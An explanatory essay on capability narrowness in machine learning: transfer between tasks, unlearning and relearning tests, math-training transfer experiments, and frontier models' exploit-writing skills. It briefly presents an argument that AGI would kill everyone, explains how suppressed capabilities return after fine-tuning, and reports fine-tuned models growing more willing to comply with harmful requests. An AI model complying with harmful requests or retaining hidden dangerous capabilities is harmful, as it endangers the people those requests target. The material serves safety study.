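# Can a machine learning system be capable at one task and incapable at its close relatives?

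## The question and how narrowness is measured

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training on one task usually also changes performance on others, which researchers call transfer. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart will usually learn cat breeds faster than an untrained network would, and a language model trained on a lot of Spanish text gets better at Italian. Developers mostly welcome transfer because they don't have to train a separate system for every task, but sometimes they want to avoid it. For example, a company may want a model that can teach cell biology but can't help anyone work with a dangerous virus. Whether this is possible depends on how narrow a capability can be, where a capability is what a system can do when someone prompts it or trains it to try.

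A well-known answer is that such narrowness is impossible. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as able as people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone. In item 8 of the copy on MIRI's website, he writes that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because "all red-car-driving algorithms generalize to the capability to drive blue cars".

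The first half is milder because it covers only the "best and easiest-found-by-optimization algorithms", which he says "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve".

### Two claims in one sentence

Taken literally, the car example covers every possible algorithm, so one counterexample would refute it. An enormous table that listed the correct steering command for every possible view over a red bonnet, and had no entries for blue ones, would drive only red cars. This probably wouldn't trouble Yudkowsky, because he is writing about what people can do soon with the methods they have. In his introduction he disclaims any argument about what is impossible in principle, and he adds that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, would probably let people build a safe superintelligence in six months.

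The milder claim is that, of all the algorithms that drive red cars well, the ones training finds most easily also drive blue cars. Yudkowsky reports no experiment for this, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A driving algorithm has to find the edges of the lane, judge the speed of the lorry ahead and brake early on a wet road, and none of these tasks depends on the car's colour. To fail on blue cars, the algorithm would need an extra part that detects the colour and makes it drive badly, and training on red cars never rewards such a part.

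*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay with a similarly bleak outlook, separates the two claims. It grants that a narrow system could probably do the tasks in question without the mental machinery for human-level reasoning across the sciences, but predicts that people will find ways to build general reasoners first. This prediction is about the order of discovery, and it could hold even if people could, with enough patience, work out how to train narrow systems.

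The milder claim has support outside Yudkowsky's circle. In August 2022, eight researchers on DeepMind's alignment team rated every item on his list, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* puts item 8 among those with the most agreement. The accompanying summary kept the clause about easily found algorithms but left out the car example. The researchers disagreed about item 5, in which Yudkowsky argues that building only weak systems won't help because somebody else will build a strong one. Some thought fairly narrow systems could help people cooperate to avoid the danger, and they listed "limited domains" among the techniques worth investigating. This is compatible with agreeing on item 8, since someone can believe that capabilities spill over by default and still think it worth trying to stop them.

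### Systems bounded by their task

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had already argued for a more hopeful view. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a pool of services, each performing a task for a client, just as existing systems translate text or recognise faces. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said more simply that AI systems do something that somebody supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources.

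His argument for narrowness rests on limited resources. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, because making a vehicle very good at one job uses up the room for another. He expects the same of software and writes that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Abilities outside the task take up computation and storage, so on this view stronger optimisation for the task removes them and makes the system narrower, provided that the objective has limits and the process penalises resource use.

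Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Drexler's examples, translation and route planning, have far less in common than Yudkowsky's, driving red cars and driving blue cars. The argument from saving resources supports Yudkowsky in the case of the cars. A system that can drive red cars needs no extra resources to drive blue ones, but it would need a few to detect the colour and switch the ability off. Pressure to economise removes abilities that take a lot of resources to maintain, but not those that need nothing extra. The remaining disagreement is about moderately related tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and repairing it, where the second ability needs some extra resources but partly overlaps with the first.

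Drexler also argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. He allows that inference blurs this boundary, but only so far, because nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. He calls the scope of a system's competence fuzzy but bounded, and says that abilities *far* from its task will be reliably absent, though he doesn't claim the same for nearby ones.

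Drexler limits the task a system performs but allows its knowledge to be broad. Wide knowledge of the world improves a translation system, and he expects developers to share knowledge freely among specialised modules wherever that helps. A translator of chemistry textbooks may well contain a lot of chemical knowledge. The distinction between task and knowledge has become more pressing with large language models, because one network now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. A developer who deploys it only to translate still has a system that can do the other two.

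In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) makes a political case for "tool AI", which he defines as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He argues that it could deliver almost everything people now hope for from AI, including new medicines and fewer road deaths. AGI falls outside the definition because nobody yet knows how to control it. He wants each country to set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, with light standards for harmless tools and strict ones for dangerous systems. AGI would stay off the market until its makers could show quantitatively that it is safe. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" at a conference in Lisbon that November. In *Keep the Future Human*, published the following March, Aguirre (2025) likewise urged closing off AGI and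 building something else, and distinguished narrow-purpose from general-purpose AI.

Tegmark defines a tool mainly by whether it can be controlled, and only loosely by how narrow it is. A self-driving car that handles every colour of paint still counts as a tool under his definition. His proposal needs a wide gap between useful tools and AGI, which item 8 doesn't rule out. The difficulty arises when a single tool's useful ability is closely related to a dangerous one. A system that designs medicines would raise this problem under any licensing scheme, and the regulator would have to ask what else the system can do.

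### How a network learns, and why abilities overlap

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in the chain are called weights. A large model has billions of them, and they start at random values. The network turns an input, such as a camera image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a steering angle or a guess at the next word.

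Training needs a measure of how wrong the output was, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss on each word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The training program then uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with fresh examples, and no one decides which weights will hold which ability.

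Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, often trillions of words of it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

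All three stages change the same weights, and this is where transfer comes from. Suppose the training program takes one small step of size $\eta$ on task A. Write $g_A$ for the gradient of the loss on A and $g_B$ for the gradient of the loss on some other task B. The loss on B then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B).$$

The product in brackets is positive when moving the same weights in the same direction improves both tasks, so training on A also lowers the loss on B. If the tasks depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the loss on B barely changes. If they pull shared weights in opposite directions, the product is negative and training on A raises the loss on B. The formula covers only a single training step. The gradients keep changing over a long run, so the product at the start is not enough to predict the final amount of transfer.

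Whether two tasks share weights depends largely on whether they share sub-skills. To predict text well, a model has to work out whom "she" refers to, in both novels and court records. Weights that do this for novels also lower the loss on court records, and learning a second copy of the skill would not lower it further. But a large network has room to store the same sub-skill twice, and it can also memorise answers without learning the sub-skill.

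Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on the same knowledge or internal machinery, so that changing one changes the other. Entanglement makes a capability difficult to remove. Training a model to get *worse* at task A moves the weights in the opposite direction from training it to improve. This flips the sign in the formula, so every task that used to gain from practice on A now gets worse.

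### What it means for a capability to be missing

Developers who try to remove a capability from a model, or prevent the model from learning it, call the unwanted subject or skill the forget domain. The retain domain is everything they want to keep, especially whatever is closest to the forget domain. The two broad strategies are data filtering, which leaves material on the forget domain out of the training data, and unlearning, which changes a model that has already trained on that material.

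Filtering training data looks more promising for keeping knowledge out of a model than for keeping skills out. Knowledge is a stock of particular facts, such as the melting point of a compound or the name of a gene, while a skill is a procedure that works on new cases, such as planning an experiment or tracing an error through a program. Drexler draws a similar distinction between information and competencies. If a fact appears in only a few hundred documents, a model trained without them will lack it, unless the model can deduce it from the rest of its training data. Skills are not confined to particular documents in this way. A model can pick up planning from cookery books or military histories, since people plan things in both, so the red-car reasoning applies more strongly to skills.

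Capability also differs from disposition, which is what a system tends to do. A chatbot that declines to answer a question may be able to answer it, since developers train refusals into most commercial models. The equivalent in the car example would be a lock that stops the engine whenever the paint is blue, which would leave the driving algorithm as general as ever. Yudkowsky relies on this distinction in item 9 of his list, the one after the cars, where he argues that the builders of a safe and useful AGI would have to run a system that has the capability to kill everybody and "has been successfully designed to not do that". He thinks safety would have to come from disposition because the capability can't be left out. Anyone testing whether it can be left out has to measure capability, which means getting the model to try, by rewording the question, showing it worked examples or training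 away the refusals.

A model may fail at a task even when it tries and still have the capability stored in its weights. A capability is suppressed if it no longer shows but returns easily, and removed if it is absent and relearning it takes about as much training as learning it the first time. Suppression and removal can produce identical test scores. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further.

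### Scores above chance

The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions on each domain. With four options, a model that guesses blindly gets 25% right, so 25 is the floor and only the points above it count as evidence of capability. The share of a capability that survives some treatment is then

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{chance}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}.$$

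In an invented example, a model scores 60 on the retain domain and 55 on the forget domain. After a developer applies an unlearning method, it scores 58 and 27.

| Invented example (chance = 25) | Before | After | Raw score kept | Above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain domain | 60 | 58 | 97% | 94% |
| Forget domain | 55 | 27 | 49% | 7% |

Measured from the guessing floor of 25, the model has kept 2 points out of 30 on the forget domain, or 7%, although the raw scores suggest it has kept half. Even those 2 points may be luck. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of a blind guesser's score is about 1.4 points, so 27 is hard to tell from guessing. On 200 questions it is about 3 points, which puts 27 within one standard deviation of chance. A score well *below* 25 would be a bad sign, since a model has to know something about the right answers to avoid them so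 consistently.

The retain score deserves just as much suspicion. Suppose the 60 was an average over ten equally weighted subjects. A fall to 58 could mean that every subject lost 2 points, or that nine lost nothing and the one closest to the forget domain lost 20. In the second case the removal was not narrow, but the average would hide that. If a developer removes virology, steady scores in history and law show very little about whether the removal was narrow. The informative retain tests are in immunology and general microbiology.

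### The relearning test

So far the example looks like a success, with 94% of performance kept outside the forget domain and 7% within it. But these scores don't show whether the lost capability was removed or only suppressed. To find out, researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model on material from the forget domain and measure how much training it takes to bring the capability back.

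The amount means little without a comparison. Any capable model learns quickly, so a rapid gain might come from ordinary learning and not from anything left in the weights. The natural comparison is a model of the same size that never trained on the forget domain, which is also the standard in formal definitions of unlearning. (For models with filtered data researchers often report a related number, the compute slowdown: how many times more training compute the filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the forget domain.)

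In the invented example, suppose the comparison model needs 20,000 training examples to climb from guessing to a score of 53. If the treated model needs 18,000 examples to get from 27 to 53, the developer can fairly say that the capability was removed. If it needs only 50, it is back to 28 of its original 30 points above chance after one four-hundredth of the comparison model's training, which is far too little to have taught it the subject. The capability was then suppressed, meaning that the knowledge was still in the weights and the unlearning method had only blocked access to it. The four scores in the table are the same in both cases. If the treated model needed 4,000 examples, part of the capability would be gone and part of it hidden.

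A careful tester also keeps the fine-tuning material separate from the test questions. If a model trains on facts about one group of viruses and then scores higher on questions about another group that the material never mentioned, the additional correct answers must have come from somewhere else, most likely from information the model had already stored.

Quick recovery proves that a capability was suppressed rather than removed, but slow recovery shows only that the methods tried so far were slow. Someone may later find a faster one, so any claim of removal is provisional.

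It is also unclear what "learning it afresh" should mean when a model still has the neighbouring abilities. A network that could drive only red cars, and had never been able to drive blue ones, would probably learn to drive blue cars within minutes of being shown a few, because lanes and brakes work as before. The comparison model would learn just as fast, so the test would count the capability as truly absent. For close neighbours, then, the amount of training the comparison model needs matters as much as the ratio between the amounts the two models need. If a model never trained on the forget domain can master it in an afternoon, developers gain almost nothing by removing the capability, even when the removal succeeds.

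## Training on mathematics and its effect on other subjects

When a company releases a new language model, it usually beats the old one on nearly all the published benchmarks (standard tests of programming, science, mathematics and so on). But the company has probably trained the model on all of these subjects, so we can't tell from the scores whether training on one subject helped with the others. A cleaner experiment is to train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on other subjects. Mathematics suits this experiment because a program can check the answers.

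### Why benchmark scores rise together

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in programming almost as well as another programming test would.

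Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation, and its weights are all positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* similarly reports a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. The number of factors is less settled. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests.

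Two quite different worlds would produce this pattern, as Epoch AI points out. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers do all of the work. A simple formula shows why the scores can't tell these worlds apart. Suppose that model $i$'s score in subject $j$ is

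$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j e_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ is a single number for each model, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the subject responds to it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is independent noise. If the first term accounts for 70% of the variation in each of two subjects, the correlation between them is 0.7, close to what Epoch AI found. The number $e_i$ could be a general ability. It could equally be the developer's budget, with a bigger budget paying for more mathematics data, more code and more chemistry, none of which helps with the other two.

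The spread in release dates also raises the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI warns that models released so far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test.

The second component of the scores provides a little evidence for the contingent world, although the component is small and only borderline significant. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. They did well on tasks such as operating a computer and comparatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding over many steps, and this did not also make the models exceptional at mathematics.

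### An index of transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 20 openly available models that other groups had trained to reason. It sorts twelve benchmarks into three sets of four: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

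For each group $g$ they averaged the model's relative gain over the base model it started from, and then divided by the gain in mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of benchmarks in the group and $R_b$ is a score on benchmark $b$. A transferability index (TI) of 50 means the model's proportional improvement elsewhere was half its proportional improvement at mathematics. A negative index means it got worse elsewhere.

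The training method predicted the index better than the model's size or family did. Nine of the fourteen models in the main comparison learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Eight of the nine improved at other reasoning tasks, but all nine got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, with indices from −3 down to −166. The other five, trained with reinforcement learning, all improved at other reasoning tasks, and four of them also improved at tasks that need little reasoning.

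This comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation. Seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while all five reinforcement-learning models started from untuned ones. For example, OpenThinker2-7B fell from its starting model's 80 to 48 on the instruction-following test. SimpleRL-7B started at 47, which left much less room for a fall, and stayed there.

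### One base model, two kinds of training

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues took one untuned model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it in different ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept those with the right final answer, and the base model learned to predict them word by word. For reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training method grades each attempt against the others on the same problem:

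$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a grade of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every grade is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The scores below are percentages. The imitation column is for the model that learned from solutions with long stretches of deliberation in them.

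| Test | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (school and competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
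| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores on all eight non-mathematics tests, while imitation lowered scores on six of them. For the reinforcement-learning model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. On the four tests that need little reasoning, they are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, which average 0.516. The index for tasks that need little reasoning is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or 29.3. The same calculation for the imitation model gives −41.2.

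The index gives most weight to tests on which the base model did badly. CoQA, where the score rose from 10 to 28, accounts for nearly nine tenths of the index's value of 29.3, which would be about 5 without it. Planning similarly dominates the other-reasoning index. Huan and colleagues report values of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation on that index, but recalculating from their scores gives about 84 and 86, so the two methods are roughly equal by this measure. The individual scores are a better guide than the index because they show that one model got better at programming while the other got worse.

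It's also doubtful that the imitation model lost these abilities. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so blind guessing should get about half of them right, and ignorance can hardly explain a score of 2.3. The score suggests that the model wasn't giving its answers in a form the marking program could read. Qwen3-14B, the version its developers finished for public use, has a switch for long deliberation, and Huan and colleagues tested it both ways. It scored 44.1 on CoQA and 70.7 on HaluEval with deliberation off, but 2.6 and 5.5 with it on, although the weights were the same. The damage may therefore be mostly a change in how the model answers. Length alone can't be the cause, because a second imitation model, trained on solutions without deliberation, still scored only 3.3 on HaluEval.

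Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. They recorded the numbers that each layer computes when processing a question, reduced them to two dimensions, and measured how far the centre of these points shifted after training. On mathematics, the average shift was 19.2 for imitation and 8.5 for reinforcement learning. But this measurement doesn't explain the losses very well, because on the tasks that need little reasoning, where imitation did the most damage, the shifts were nearly the same, at 38.2 for imitation and 36.9 for reinforcement learning.

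Their second measurement fits better. They checked how the base model would have ranked every token (a word or piece of a word) in each trained model's answers. In one mathematics puzzle, 390 tokens of the imitation model's answer had changed rank, against 15 for the reinforcement learning model. In a request for a resignation email, the counts were 158 and 14. Many of the imitation model's changed tokens were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a mathematical solution but not a resignation email, and the model produced more than 3,000 tokens of deliberation without writing the email.

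A plausible reason is that the imitation loss, $-\log p$ on each word, penalises every departure from the teacher's wording, even where the wording doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning trains on text the model has written itself, so it mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the model was already likely to write. The learning rate, which scales each training step, may also explain part of the gap, since the researchers set it fifty times higher for imitation.

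The result seemed to confirm the claim in the title of a paper from earlier that year, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and on street navigation, then changed the rules or the look of the scene. What the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new versions, but what they learned through imitation didn't. The models still needed a round of imitation first, because without it their output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

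### Results with longer training

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the slogan. It repeated the imitation experiment on the same base model with about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a lot, programming and science had improved only a little, and instruction following had got worse, much as Huan and colleagues had found after one and a half passes. As training continued, scores on several tests dipped and recovered. After eight passes, the model was better than the base model at programming (37.5 to 55.1), graduate-level science (44.1 to 63.3), instruction following (64.2 to 68.9) and spotting invented facts (54.7 to 72.8).

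Answers became very long early in training, then shortened as the scores recovered. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model first learns to imitate the style of careful reasoning and only later learns to reason carefully. With the number of training steps fixed, the model scored higher on science after seeing 2,500 examples eight times (59.9) than after seeing 20,000 examples once (46.8).

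The testing procedure probably affects the results too. The same untuned model scored 35.7 on HaluEval in one laboratory and 54.7 in the other, and this 19-point gap is larger than many of the effects in dispute.

The most informative experiment replaced mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The game teaches almost no mathematics, but its worked solutions are full of trial, checking and backtracking. Training on them raised the base model's AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to 41.7 and its science score from 44.1 to 53.0. Training on varied mathematics problems, with the deliberation cut out of the solutions, raised the scores only to 17.0 and 48.3. The improvement therefore came mainly from learning to try, check and backtrack, and less from the subject of the problems.

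Imitation doesn't always succeed, even with longer training. When Ren and colleagues trained a model on short solutions of mixed quality written by people, its programming score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 and never recovered. A small model with 1.7 billion weights gained almost nothing from the good data, and training on Countdown barely helped a weaker 20-billion-weight model with mathematics. Even in the successful runs, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

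Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another way the usual comparison puts imitation at a disadvantage. Reinforcement learning typically gives the model several attempts at each problem, eight in their case, while the imitation model sees one solution. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation with one solution per problem did worse. Imitation caught up when they increased its data to about 138,000 solutions, the number reinforcement learning had used. About 98,000 of these had the wrong final answer but seemed to help anyway, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

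To explain why larger datasets help, Hou and colleagues had another language model label the method used in each solution. Most solutions used one of a few common methods, but larger datasets included more of the rare ones. Models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often, and successfully, on questions outside mathematics. Training on the study's best mixture of solutions beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of those solutions came from a copy of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit may have come from that earlier training.

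Some researchers still hold the older view. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 55% after the first stage and to 65% after the second. The paper attributes much of the first increase to the model learning the expected answer format, and the actual transfer to reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists studies on both sides. On the present evidence, the training method matters less than Huan and colleagues supposed, and the quantity and quality of the data matter more.

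### Which subjects gained

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected problems in mathematics and five other domains: code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six.

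Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved very little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. In the first three domains, scores rose more on easy tests than on hard ones. A model trained on an even mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, so the domains hardly interfered with each other.

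Training on harder problems worsened transfer to some tasks. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult mathematics problems in the training data, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly basic programming, fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

The sharpest contrast comes from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model that another group had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 on AIME 2024 and 0.5 on zebra puzzles. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9 and 45.2. To a person these puzzles look like close relatives of competition mathematics, since both need patient deduction. (The test gives partial credit, so a score near zero may again owe something to the format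 of the answers.)

Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the pattern. Pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so later training on almost anything nearby may be enough to bring out a model's ability in these subjects. The data includes far fewer logic grids, so the model has to learn something new to solve them. The experiment didn't vary the pretraining, so the cause could instead be that logic puzzles share fewer sub-skills with the other domains.

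They did test part of the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. On AIME, the untuned 7-billion-weight model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, so training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead, which suggests a new ability. However, these results shift with the settings used to generate the answers, and at 32 billion weights the trained model stayed ahead on AIME too.

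The results of Hou and colleagues also point to abilities the model had before training. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to biology and offers up to ten options per question, so it did no better than guessing. Afterwards it scored 45.7. Mathematics problems can't have taught it law or biology, so it must already have known many of the answers and failed to give them properly. The average score across twelve tests rose by ten points, and three of the tests, including this one, account for about eight of those points.

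Training on code can also improve performance in mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained their 14-billion-weight model on programming alone, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 60.3, close to the 66.0 it reached after training on mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which uses calculated performance guarantees rather than measured accuracies, finds that mathematics is the most useful subject to train on and that SQL, a language for querying databases, is the most isolated.

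The training problems may not need to involve reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second network scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. A developer who wanted a model to stay weak at mathematics could not rely on leaving mathematics out of reinforcement learning, because the model would already have gained most of the ability in pretraining.

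## Security skills in models not trained on security

The experiments on mathematics used models small enough for academic groups to retrain. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar effect in some of the most capable models built by then. It said they had become good at breaking into computer systems, although it had not trained them to do so.

Computer security is closely related to programming. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an intruder could misuse, and an exploit is working code that misuses it. People find vulnerabilities by reading code closely and asking what happens when the input is strange, which is also how careful programmers look for bugs. Writing an exploit is less like ordinary programming and usually takes a long series of steps that all have to work.

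### What Anthropic said about each model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its security skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox web browser, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written two in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities.

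Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and added that whatever makes a model better at repairing vulnerabilities also makes it better at exploiting them. This is the kind of spillover Yudkowsky describes. But only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

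Later in April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and reported efforts to "differentially reduce" its security skills, that is, to lower them while leaving its other skills alone. Its scores are consistent with some success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, a report on that model's abilities and risks, lists a 1.2% success rate for Opus 4.7 on Firefox exploits, barely better than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 74% for Opus 4.6 on the same test. But Anthropic has not published scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts, so it's hard to know how much difference they made.

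Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. The summary of its system card and the description of its training don't mention whether Anthropic avoided security tasks, although Quartz (2026) later reported that it had. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released on 30 June, that it had not deliberately trained the model on security tasks and that any skill the model showed probably came from general improvement. It repeated this almost word for word in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July.

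The press made the statement about Opus 5 sound stronger. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had deliberately withheld such training, and SecurityWeek wrote that the company presented the model's weakness at exploits as a deliberate outcome. "We did not deliberately train" is a weaker claim than "we deliberately did not train", because it would also be true if the company had other priorities.

Anthropic's strongest models at security are in the Mythos line. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June alongside Fable 5, which is open to the general public, and describes the two as configurations of one model. The security chapter of the Opus 5 system card opens by comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 but doesn't explain how Mythos 5 got its skills. The equivalent passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, doesn't mention security training, though this omission may or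 may not be significant.

### The scores

The Opus 5 card gives results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the same tests. The last column of the table, calculated from those results, shows how far Opus 5 moved from the level of Opus 4.8 towards that of Mythos 5:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}.$$

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
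|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| Firefox, attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that runs open-source programs on automatically generated input to find faults. Anthropic's test of the same name uses about 830 targets in 228 of these programs and gives the model no hint of what might be wrong. A model counts as finding a flaw if it at least makes the program crash in a way that points to a security problem. A complete exploit takes control of what the program does next.

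In the Firefox test, the model starts with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in a version of the browser, and has to turn one into a working exploit. It gets five attempts per group, 250 in all, and some of the browser's usual defences are absent. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages, with defences switched on.

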